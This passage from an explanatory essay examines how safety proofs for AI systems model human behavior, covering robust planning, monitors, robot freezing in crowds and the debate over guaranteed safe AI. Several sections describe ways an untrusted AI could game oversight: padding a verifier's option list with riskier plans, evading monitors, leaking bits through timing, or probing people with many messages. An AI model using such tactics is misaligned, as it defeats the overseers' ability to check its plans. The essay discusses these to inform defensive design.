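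max over q in K of λ ln Σₓ q(x) exp(r(x)/λ).

With λ = 0.2, the score of "go" rises from a worst case of 5% inside the set to 42%. The imaginary opponent chooses a worker who fails to yield 89% of the time, and subtracting the penalty for that choice leaves 42%. The score of "creep" barely changes, from 0.1% to 0.105%, because the opponent gains little by making workers less likely to yield. The rule therefore penalizes plans that rely on people, even when the designers can't say how people might differ from the models.

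The score isn't itself a bound on harm. It follows from the definition that

true harm ≤ score + λ × (relative entropy between real behavior and the nearest model).

For the distracted worker, the relative entropy is about 0.56. This gives a bound of 11% for "creep" with λ = 0.2, far above the true 0.8%, and a bound of 0.83% with λ = 0.01. Any λ gives a valid bound, but calculating it requires knowing how far real behavior is from the set, which can't be derived from the theory.

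If λ is infinite, the opponent can't leave the set, and the score is the ordinary worst case. A worst-case planner is unsure which model in the set is right but acts as if one of them must be. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude "misspecification neutral". They prove that, within their family of rules, only ordinary worst-case planning has this property.

The protective belt also leaves out any behavior to which every structured model gives zero probability, such as a worker climbing onto the cart for a ride. Relative entropy is infinite for such behavior, so the opponent can never choose it, although it can make a rare behavior common.

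Adding models to the set can close such a gap, and for a fixed λ it never lowers a plan's score. But with more models in the set, designers may have less reason to fear that all of them are wrong. They could then raise λ, which may lower the score again. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if a planner allows for too many ways of being wrong, the analysis may be of little use for the decision.

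### Learning from hypotheses that leave people open

Another approach is to use the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism, which let an agent learn without an exact description of its environment. A hypothesis counts as true if its credal set contains the actual distribution.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies this idea to an agent that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown results. In one example, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another leads from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average total number of trips to the beach and cinema is fixed but unknown, and so is the average number of trips on the third road. How residents divide their trips between beach and cinema can change from day to day for any reason, including the timing of the lights. Each possible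 pair of averages defines one credal set, and the agent has to learn which pair is correct.

Kosoy compares the program's results with the best it could guarantee if it knew the right credal set. The total shortfall, called regret, grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so over a hundred times as many days, the average daily shortfall is about ten times smaller. The proof allows drivers to change their habits in response to earlier decisions, but only within the credal set. If bad timing made residents stay at home, so that the combined average fell, no hypothesis would be true and the proof would no longer apply.

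Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to a much wider range of problems, including tasks with many steps. Among their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but people's behavior needs a set of probabilities and may depend on how the robot has treated them before. For tasks with H steps, S states and A actions, they prove that the regret after T attempts is at most about

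H√(S³AT),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they don't know whether a fast one can achieve a similar bound.

Several of the agent's hypotheses can be true at once. The cart might start with one under which workers yield at least 95% of the time, another under which they yield at least half the time, and a third under which they may do anything. If distracted workers yield only 60% of the time, the first is false but the other two are still true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. The cart therefore still gets roughly what the 50% hypothesis guarantees, even though it loses the guarantee of the 95% hypothesis. Including a hypothesis that allows people to do anything ensures that at least one hypothesis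 is true, as long as the agent is right about everything else, such as the brake.

But low regret is a weak form of safety. If the regret were exactly √T and each injury reduced reward by one unit, the shortfall over 10,000 crossings could equal 100 injuries. Learning also requires trying things out. Kosoy's algorithm builds on a method that chooses the option with the best optimistic estimate, because even a disappointing result at least provides information. A gatekeeper that has to keep the first crossing safe can't learn about workers this way.

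### Adjusting to surprising behavior

A system can also check its assumptions while it runs. Dalrymple proposed monitoring the sensor readings and estimates on which a safety proof depends, to detect when the real surroundings differ from the model in ways that could affect safety. The backup policy can then take over. Ammann's revised thesis keeps this monitoring as an extra layer of defense. Trust still depends mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

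The response to a surprise can be gradual. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a method for a small drone that flies around a walking person. The drone's model assumes that people prefer direct routes to their goals:

probability of a movement ∝ exp(β × value of that movement to the person).

This has the same form as the quantal response model of attackers, but Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person's behavior, instead of how rational the person is.

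The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every movement, giving less weight to older observations. When someone walks straight toward a known goal, high values of β become more likely and the drone predicts a narrow path. When the person swerves around a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model, low values become more likely and the prediction spreads out. The planner rejects any point on its path where the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1%.

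The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with one that always trusted its model and one that never did. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well. When there was a spill the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone reached its goal soonest and almost always kept a safe distance, while the others came closer. When people walked to a goal the drones didn't know about, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

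The walks were recorded, so nobody could react to the drone, and the model assumes that people don't react. The experiment therefore can't show how the method would cope with workers who learn to ignore a cart. The method also uses the risk at a flight's most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole flight, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on the drone to replan as the danger becomes clearer.

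Planning with a spread-out prediction is also less cautious than planning for the worst case. Suppose a model predicts that the person is equally likely to be in any of 200 places. Each place has a probability of 0.5%, so a path through any one of them passes the 1% check, even if the person is walking straight toward the drone. A worst-case planner with a reachable set would reject all of these paths.

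### Alarms that come too late

The more evidence a monitor needs, the more slowly it reacts. A simple alarm for the cart could keep a score that starts at 1. Each failure to yield multiplies the score by 8, and each yield multiplies it by about 0.63. Each factor is the probability of that outcome for the distracted worker divided by its probability for the worst worker in the set (40% / 5% and 60% / 95%). The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If workers yield at least 95% of the time, the chance that it ever goes off is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

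If workers are distracted from the start, the alarm takes about seven crossings on average to go off, and it can't go off before the second failure to yield. Under "go", each failure causes an injury, so the cart has hurt at least two people by then. Under "creep", the chance of an injury before the alarm is about 5%. Monitoring therefore works best for plans that stay fairly safe under the behavior it is meant to detect.

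A long record of good behavior makes this alarm slower. After 100 yields in a row, the score is about 10⁻²⁰. If workers then stop yielding altogether, the alarm goes off only after 24 failures, and the chance that the creeping cart injures someone before then is about 38%. Designers can prevent this delay by never letting the score fall below 1, so that two failures in a row always set off the alarm. But the alarm will then go off about once every 150 crossings even if workers yield 95% of the time.

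The alarm must also leave enough time for the backup policy to work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) studies a controller that replans continually and switches to a fallback when a monitor detects a fault in its perception. It compares when the alarm sounds with when the fault first occurs. The paper certifies that the whole system meets its safety definition if engineers tuned the monitor on data collected with the same kind of controller, and if the environment's probabilities have not changed since. If people behave differently under a new plan, the second condition fails.

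A monitor can also miss the problem entirely. If the cart's camera classifies a kneeling worker as a pallet, the monitor records no failure to yield and the score doesn't change. Training can make this worse if designers reward a policy for avoiding alarms, because the search may find behavior that the monitor can't detect.

A fallback can fail because of the same error as the main system. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs an example from October 2, 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless Cruise taxi then ran over her, leaving her underneath it. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the taxi stopped and began to request guidance from remote staff. But its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling out of the lane. About 0.05 seconds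 after stopping, it started moving again without waiting for an answer and dragged her 20 feet. A side camera showed part of her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognize that someone was trapped. If the taxi had been programmed to stay where it was until someone had looked at the camera images, the fallback wouldn't have depended on the software's classification of the crash.

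## What caution costs

Wider sets, protective belts and fallbacks all protect people by rejecting plans, and some of the rejected plans would have been safe. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Dalrymple named paralysis, where the AI system does nothing, as the most likely way for this kind of agenda to fail. A gatekeeper that never passes a plan falls short of even the low standard for usefulness in a revised version of the ARIA thesis. Dalrymple suggests there that countries might agree to use advanced AI only inside safeguarded systems if those systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI and reached their main goal within 15 years.

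### How a guarantee becomes vacuous

If one set of models contains another, every plan's worst case is at least as bad over the larger set. Widening a set can improve coverage, but it can never make a failing plan pass. The table shows the results of widening the set for the warehouse cart step by step, with the usual 1% limit.

| What a worker may do | Go | Creep | Wait | Plans that pass |
|--|--|--|--|--|
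| Yield at least 99.5% of the time | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0 | All three |
| Yield at least 95% of the time | 5% | 0.1% | 0 | Creep and wait |
| Yield as rarely as never | 100% | 2% | 0 | Wait |
| Anything, including self-injury without the cart | 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

The set in the last row contains every possible worker, so its coverage is perfect. But one of those workers jumps off the loading dock whatever the cart does, so the bound is 100% even when the cart is switched off. The bound is true, but it doesn't help in choosing a plan because it is the same for every plan.

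Ordinary accidents can have the same effect. Suppose the specification limits the chance of an injury anywhere in the warehouse to 1% a month, but falls from ladders alone injure someone in 2% of months. Then no plan for the cart can pass.

A worst-case bound can also become uninformative over a long task. "Creep" has a worst-case chance of harm of 0.1% per crossing, so the bound on the chance of at least one harm in 5,000 crossings is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If workers yield 99.9% of the time, the true chance is about 9.5%.

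Shrinking the set of models causes the opposite error. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment with exploding rewards, a safeguard that kept only a few models usually underestimated the harm of options that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

### Counting only the harm that the AI adds

The programme's founding document, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), gives an example of a specification that ignores harm the AI didn't cause. It runs the world model twice with the same values for everything unknown, once with the AI in control and once with an AI that does nothing. It then requires that

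P(someone is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if the AI did nothing) < 0.0001.

A fall from a ladder no longer counts against a plan if it also happens in the run where the system does nothing. Doing nothing always passes, because the two runs being compared are then identical, so at least one plan passes however wide the set of models is. Ammann's revised thesis keeps the comparison with doing nothing as an example of what a specification might express.

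The formula helps less with people who react to the AI. A worker who steps in front of moving carts but is safe around parked ones still counts in full, so if the set of models includes such workers, the worst-case harm of "go" remains 100%.

Designers also need a model of what would have happened without the AI, and they can't check it directly. Suppose the cart injures a worker in 3% of deliveries. If the cart did nothing, a person with a forklift would make the deliveries and injure the worker in 2.5% of them. The chance that the cart injures a worker the forklift would have spared is then between 0.5% and 3%. It is 0.5% (3% − 2.5%) if the cart would also cause an injury in every delivery where the forklift would, and 3% if the two would never cause injuries in the same delivery. Designers can't work out the true figure from injury rates, however many records they have, because each delivery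 is made by either the cart or the forklift.

A verifier that takes the worst case over this unknown connection has to use 3%, so applying the formula excuses none of the harm. The verifier also has to blame the cart for every fall from a ladder, unless the model specifies that the same falls happen in both runs. The designers can specify this by giving the workers' choices the same name in both runs, as in Liell-Cock and Staton's system, but this assumes that the cart doesn't affect who falls.

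Comparing the harm expected with and without the AI can let an optimizer exploit model errors again. A plan looks safer if the model understates the harm with the AI or overstates the harm without it. A model that overestimates ordinary warehouse accidents therefore makes the check more lenient, even though an auditor might consider it cautious. An optimizer that compares many plans will tend to find ones whose victims, according to the model, would have been hurt anyway. To err on the side of safety, the set of models has to include some in which people are safe without the AI.

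Comparing with inaction also gives the wrong result for people who depend on the AI. If an insulin pump gives no insulin, the patient is harmed in both the actual run and the inaction run, so the formula records no harm. If a verifier that runs during operation restarts the comparison from the present moment, it will excuse harm that the AI set in motion earlier. For example, once a cart has parked across a fire exit, people can't get out even if the cart then does nothing. ARIA's formula avoids this by comparing complete runs. A verifier that works step by step would have to keep the original baseline.

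### Comparing each plan with the best alternative

A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best available plan would have done in the same circumstances. Minimax regret chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. An accident that no plan could prevent adds the same loss to every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2012) illustrates the rule with a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake or ten, depending on the height of the stairs, and the client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or stop and check. The last column adds a fourth option that doubles the stakes of continuing.

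| Action | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with the fourth option |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| Double the stakes | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

With the original three options, a worst-case planner goes back, because the other two can lose money. A planner that uses minimax regret checks instead, so the robot may still complete the delivery.

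The weighted version multiplies the regret under each model by that model's weight, which depends on how well it has predicted so far. Suppose a passer-by truthfully reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of their being intact is 90% if one cupcake is broken and about 35% if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake model falls from 1 to 0.39. The largest weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,900, while that of checking is still 4,999, so the robot continues. The rule becomes less cautious as evidence comes in. But Halpern and Leung stress that the weights should be updated this way only if the process behind the observations is stable, and it isn't stable if workers get used to the carts or fed up with them.

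Although the robot never chooses the fourth option, its presence raises the regret of checking to 14,999 and makes continuing the best choice. If a verifier measures regret against the plans that an untrusted AI proposes, the AI can make a risky plan look reasonable by adding an even riskier one with a large possible payoff. A search that can vary the list of options could also add such a plan without anyone intending it. Designers can fix the comparison list in advance, and the definitions in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) allow it to differ from the list of plans under consideration. But designers still need to know what each plan on the comparison list would have achieved, even though most of these plans will never be carried out.

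Minimizing regret doesn't limit harm either. Suppose the time saved by "go" is worth 10 units, an injury counts as a loss of 100, and workers yield at least 95% of the time. In the worst case, when they yield exactly 95% of the time, "go" is worth 10 − 5 = 5 units on average and "wait" is worth 0. If these are the only plans, "go" has no expected regret under any model, although it may injure people five times as often as the specification allows. A gatekeeper can avoid this by keeping the limit and using regret only to choose among plans that meet it, but then a plan that exceeds the limit is still rejected, however low its regret.

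### Assuming less about people, or attempting less

Designers can also remove far-fetched behavior from the set. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, point out that no self-driving car can be safe against every possible driver, because other drivers could easily force a collision. The drivers in their simulation always brake in time to avoid one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer justify this by arguing that a real car would probably have a separate crash-prevention system, and that drivers are hard to model just before a crash.

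The warehouse designers could similarly leave out the worker who jumps off the dock, and justify the 95% figure on the grounds that only trained staff use the aisle. That justification must also hold under the optimizer's plan. If the plan saves time by parking carts in the visitors' corridor, visitors, whom the 95% figure doesn't cover, will start walking through the aisle. Writing "staff only" in the model wouldn't prevent this, but a gate that opens only for staff would keep the assumption true under all such plans.

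Designers need to know less about people when the task is narrower. Dalrymple gives the example of robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently damaging buildings, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script. Dalrymple expects that designers could specify such a task without causing paralysis. The script removes most of the ways an optimizer could exploit errors in its model of how people respond to persuasion. But the designers still don't know what a homeowner will do when a robot is on the roof, and the optimizer still chooses when the robots arrive and where they put their ladders. ARIA also looked for applications where someone already runs the system by approximate or costly means, so that the new controller could be compared with existing practice. Designers can then measure how caution affects performance and reject a safe controller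 that does worse than the method it would replace.

### Doing nothing by default

Frequent rejections are tolerable if the gatekeeper has something safe to do instead. The founding thesis describes one such arrangement, the "black-box simplex architecture". Before each action, the verifier must confirm that a backup controller could very likely return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The previous check already confirmed that the backup can very likely recover from the current state, so the system shouldn't end up with no safe way out.

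How much this protects people depends on the model of what they do while the machine stands still. In the cart's model, waiting causes no harm. Suppose that impatient workers in fact squeeze past a waiting cart and get hurt 0.5% of the time. If the verifier rejects 40% of crossings, waiting alone adds 0.2% to the average harm per crossing, and stricter checks add more. The error causes harm even if no search finds it, because the cart waits after every rejection. There is some similar evidence from real machines. Sunberg and Kochenderfer cite reports that a self-driving car can be unsafe if it is much more cautious than human drivers.

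### Robots that stop in a crowd

Researchers have studied paralysis most directly in robots that move among pedestrians. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) defines the "freezing robot problem", in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once the surroundings get complicated enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), overly cautious predictions of where nearby people will go can together block every possible movement. Better forecasts of each person's path aren't enough to solve this, because a dense crowd may have no gap until people make room.

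Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, where a robot had to travel six meters through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. An operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe if it came within a meter of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding the other. One planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it calculated to be safe. It was always safe, but it stopped moving when there were more than 0.55 people per square meter, in effect waiting for the crowd to thin out.

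A more flexible planner, which predicted where people were going but assumed that they wouldn't respond to the robot, was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs. Trautman and colleagues explain that it found no safe path through the crowd and the robot crept along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. The planner that expected people to cooperate was unsafe in 21 of 108 runs. Here the less cautious assumption made the robot safer and more useful.

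This assumption is risky because the cooperative planner picks the most probable combination of its own path and everyone else's, much like the planner in the left-turn experiment, which chose both cars' paths and nearly hit every driver who failed to yield. In the cafeteria, the robot was slow, people had time to step aside, and an operator stood nearby. Even there, one customer noticed what the robot was doing and kept moving in front of it. All the autonomous planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square meter, where customers stood almost shoulder to shoulder.

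Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, argue that robots are too timid or too pushy even in thin crowds because they misjudge how willing people are to make room. In their simulated example, a robot and a pedestrian approach a door wide enough for both. If the robot assumes the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, it makes a needless detour. If it assumes the pedestrian is as flexible at the door as in open space, it expects them to slow down and then rush through the gap, and it plans to rush as well. The two pass smoothly only when the robot's model allows for people becoming more accommodating near the door. Planning over a wider set of models would also have covered this pedestrian, but it would have made the robot more timid.

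More recent work measures how much worse a planner performs when it treats calibrated uncertainty as a strict limit. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot crossing a ten-meter square among 4 to 12 pedestrians. One rival planner drew a region around each pedestrian's predicted position, resized it according to recent prediction errors, and had to stay outside it. Against a stream of eight oncoming pedestrians, this planner averaged 102 seconds and never reached the goal within the time allowed, while the paper's own system averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in nine of ten trials. In a test where pedestrians' behavior shifted, the rival's regions repeatedly became infinitely large, which made their guarantee useless in practice because no movement can avoid an infinite region.

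The system treats the regions as a penalty when it searches for a path, then checks the path against them. If the path fails, the system checks a few prepared maneuvers, including braking, instead of assuming they are safe. The table gives averages from an experiment with eight pedestrians.

| How the planner uses the regions | Time to goal | Closest distance to a person |
|--|--|--|
| Very heavy penalty for entering them | 46.8 s | 0.65 m |
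| Lighter penalty, no check | 26.8 s | 0.52 m |
| Lighter penalty, then a check | 28.8 s | 0.56 m |

The check added two seconds and recovered some of the distance. The most cautious planner still kept the greatest distance on average, though its results varied widely. Ten trials per setting are too few to compare collision rates.

The system keeps moving partly because its guarantee is weaker. Guo and colleagues bound how often the robot comes too close over a long run, and the bound includes the fraction of steps at which no action passed the check. When the regions are too large for any safe move, the robot brakes anyway and the bound rises, so caution weakens the guarantee instead of increasing the travel time.

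Other planners replace the worst-case limit with a less strict one. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a robot to reach its goal under a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. This limit is stricter than one on the overall average but allows more plans than a worst-case limit. However, it again requires probabilities, which determine which outcomes belong to the worst fraction.

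### Planning for too wide a range of drivers

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how a planner performs when it expects people to vary more, or less, than they do. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway within a kilometer. Other drivers ranged from timid to aggressive, and the car could infer their traits only from how they drove. Crashes were impossible in the simulation, so a run counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked hard or became unusually slow.

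The most cautious planner assumed that every driver's traits changed randomly from moment to moment, so it could not learn anything about individual drivers. It could be very safe, but it never reached the target lane more than 80% of the time, however much weight the researchers gave to safety. Planners that estimated each driver's traits did better on both safety and reaching the lane. Rectangular sets of models limit worst-case planners in a similar way.

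The researchers then kept the planners' assumed range of drivers fixed and varied the real range from one-fifth to twice that width. When real drivers varied less than the planners assumed, the planners did nearly as well as one that knew every driver's traits. When real drivers varied more, performance fell significantly. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend assuming a range that is too wide rather than one that is too narrow.

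This result supports using wide sets of models, but not worst-case planning over them. The planners averaged over the possible drivers and updated the average as they observed each driver, so an aggressive type that didn't fit a particular driver soon stopped affecting the plan. A worst-case planner with the same set of models would have kept preparing for that type.

Giving safety more weight didn't always make the drive safer. For some of the planners with an inaccurate model of other drivers, a heavier penalty for unsafe events reduced hard braking per kilometer but increased the share of runs that included an unsafe event. The researchers attribute this to the car driving more cautiously and so taking longer to change lanes, which gave it more time to run into situations its model hadn't predicted.

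## The dispute over whether sets of models are enough

Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI agree that a safety proof is only as reliable as its world model. They disagree about whether anyone can build a set of models that includes what people will really do and still lets useful plans pass the safety check. Most of this debate has been in forum posts, comments and talks, with hardly any experiments, so it matters a lot whether each argument holds for models of people.

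### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but is not a co-author. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model only shifts the difficulty, because developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds thinks they would do better to ask directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't happen.

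Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every safety strategy, because all of them rest on beliefs about the world that could be false. They argue that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

The first part of this reply is sound, since an engineer who lists the dangers of a warehouse cart also assumes something about workers, usually without writing it down. The second part is less convincing, because a system can be reasonably safe even if no one can prove it. A warehouse might start with one cart in one aisle and stop if near misses become common. This approach assumes that near misses come before injuries, but it doesn't require a model of how workers respond to every possible plan. However, it gives less assurance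 than a proof and doesn't help where the first failure would be a catastrophe.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers Hatfield-Dodds by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model can accurately predict that a temperature is below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Similarly, a set of models can correctly predict that workers yield at least 95% of the time without predicting what any one worker will do. Ammann, a co-author of the original paper who now directs ARIA's programme, wants models that err only by including too many possibilities.

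Ammann's example of a good-enough simplification comes from a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind. Its designers couldn't easily simulate the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified limit on its error. It also describes the bat, not the opponent, and a mistake loses only a point.

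In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models can be sound without being vacuous. The cart example shows that this is too sweeping. "Creep" meets the 1% limit even if only half of all workers yield, because it relies mostly on the brake. But nobody has found an equivalent of the brake for an AI whose plans depend on what people believe.

Hatfield-Dodds also thought that monitoring a system for surprises was an excellent idea, but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring and a guarantee are compatible, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring checks for signs that it is wrong. Still, the name "guaranteed safe" implies more than a conditional guarantee, and another commenter, who works on the approach and sees it as one imperfect layer of protection among several, considered it a misnomer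 for that reason.

### Whether a dangerous AI implies that good models exist

Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow for models of people that humans have to audit. An AI that carries out one plan needs to know how people will respond to that plan, while a verifier needs a bound for every plan the optimizer might submit. Similarly, a bank that wants to guarantee that no customer will ever fall for any trick has to know far more about its customers than a con artist who makes a living from a single trick.

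An AI can also succeed with poor predictions if it can keep trying. Suppose it sends a thousand people different messages and continues with whichever ones get a reply. It will find a message that works without a model that could have identified it beforehand. A gatekeeper, however, is supposed to recognize the dangerous message before anyone receives it.

Even if an accurate model of people exists, it may be only in the weights of a neural network, where overseers can't read it. They could ask the AI to write out what it knows, but they would then have to check the work of the system they are trying to contain. Ammann therefore opposes fully automating the modeling. Narrower AI systems would instead help human experts write the models, and people could still audit the result.

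The argument also leaves out accidents. When the optimizer sends a cart across the aisle because the model overestimates how often workers yield, the harm comes from a bad prediction. This can happen even if no accurate model of the workers exists.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may be much easier to write than a readable policy, since the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They treat which is easier in a given field as an empirical question. When the world contains people, the comparison favors the policy, because a model of human behavior is itself a policy that gives what a person does in each situation. The rules of chess avoid this difficulty by listing the legal moves without predicting which one the opponent will choose, and a nondeterministic model of people does the same with their possible actions. But the rules of chess allow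 the opponent only a few dozen moves at a time, and a strong player often has a good answer to all of them, whereas the bare list of a worker's possible actions left the cart with no option except to wait.

### How much of a person a proof has to include

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious threats from AI all eventually involve people, so strong guarantees would require precise models of human bodies and minds. For example, designers trying to prove that a chatbot's answer can't be used to misinform wouldn't know whose mind to model, because someone might post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. Dickson also cites a project in which Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Even self-driving cars, a simpler case that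 has attracted a great deal of investment, come with no formal guarantee that they won't crash.

A commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose much narrower proofs, such as one that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens. Ammann adds that complete data about the starting conditions matter only for exact predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, scientists might check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

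Dickson asks for too much precision, since proving that a worker standing four meters away can't reach the cart in time doesn't require a brain scan. But the virus check works because every infection has to pass through the same physical step, and persuasion has no known step like that. A check that rejected every message that might change someone's mind would be sound, but it would also block good advice.

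Another comment on Dickson's post describes the same difficulty in software. A program can crash someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests if the server has an undiscovered bug. A proof that rules this out would have to cover every flaw in the server as well as the program. People also have weaknesses that nobody has listed, and a series of messages can do harm even if each one is harmless on its own.

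Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is good advice for the cart, but it doesn't help with the workers, because nobody designs them. Omohundro also expects powerful hostile AI to search for flaws in our models of the world. That comment was about physics, where the models are extremely good, and flaws are much easier to find in models of people.

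Ammann concedes that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their behavior, and that it isn't promising for chatbots. Electrical grids, supply chains and research management are better candidates.

A grid shows what the law of large numbers requires. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of their total use is

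√1,000,000 = 1,000 kilowatts,

or 0.1% of the total. If every pair of households instead has a correlation of just 0.01, it is

√(1,000,000 + 1,000,000 × 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100,000 kilowatts,

or 10% of the total.

A grid controller can create such a correlation itself. If it cuts the price of electricity at 2 a.m. to use up spare power, thousands of electric cars may start charging at the same moment. Records from before the price cut would show households behaving almost independently. An optimizer that relied on those records would underestimate the surge, because large groups of people are easier to predict only when the plan doesn't coordinate them. The set of models therefore has to include some in which customers all react to the same signal.

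### Limiting what the AI can communicate

Ammann's proposals are meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested limiting what reaches people instead of trying to predict them.

The idea starts from a safeguard in Ammann's post. The AI must prove that its solution is the only correct one. It can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The overseers assume that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than some number of bits, and they stop using the AI before it has conveyed that many.

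Since many tasks have more than one correct solution, Ammann would also accept a limit on how much freedom the AI has in choosing among them. A short calculation shows what such a limit achieves. Suppose there are 2ᵏ acceptable outputs, and that an output chosen at random causes harm with probability p. Then

harm from the worst output ≤ 2ᵏ × p,

because p is the average over all the outputs, and the worst one alone contributes its own probability divided by 2ᵏ. If p is one in a million, an AI with ten bits of choice can raise the risk to at most about 0.1%. With 20 bits, the bound exceeds 100% and excludes nothing.

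This bound holds however well the AI understands people. But someone still has to estimate p, and showing with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. The commenter who proposed the limit also noted that the AI could get around it by sending extra information through the timing of its answers, and that researchers who study its internal workings might read messages there. Nobody knows how many bits are safe, and a thousand bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than a thousand over a year.

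A proof of uniqueness also does not prevent model exploitation. Suppose the task is to find the fastest cart schedule that meets the 1% limit in the model, and only one schedule qualifies. If the model underestimates the danger of hurrying workers, that schedule will probably hurry them. Even an AI with no wish to deceive anyone would submit it, with a valid proof that it is the only correct answer. The limit on bits protects people from messages hidden in a plan, but the plan itself is safe only if the model covers how people will react to it.

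### Leaving people out of the model

In the post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that researchers put more effort into AI designs that don't model people at all. Much safety research instead has the AI learn about human values from what people say, do or approve of. An AI that has learned very little about people is less likely to come up with ways to manipulate them, but it is also harder to supervise, because an AI that learns to satisfy human overseers learns about people in the process. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models seems difficult.

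Their concern is what the AI itself knows, not what the verifier's world model contains. An optimizer can exploit errors in a model of people without knowing anything about people, as the program that sped up the cart did by following a formula. Leaving people out of the verifier's model helps only if the specification doesn't depend on what they do. Otherwise the omission is an unstated assumption about people. If the verifier's model includes people, an AI that searches for plans in that model, or finds out why its plans failed, can learn about people from it.

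One way to leave people out of a specification is to limit something physical. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie's explanation of an earlier version of Dalrymple's proposal, gives one of his examples. To protect someone's hearing, designers don't have to understand music, only keep the sound below 80 decibels. For the cart, they could limit its speed and force so that even a direct hit wouldn't injure anyone. But a limit on volume doesn't prevent harm from what a voice says, such as telling a worker to step into the path of a forklift.

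The table gives some tasks from the debate. The last column shows how human behavior can still matter to the outcome.

| Task | What the proof can rely on | How people can still matter |
|--|--|--|
| Blocking logins without the right credentials | Code, hardware and cryptography | Someone gives a password away |
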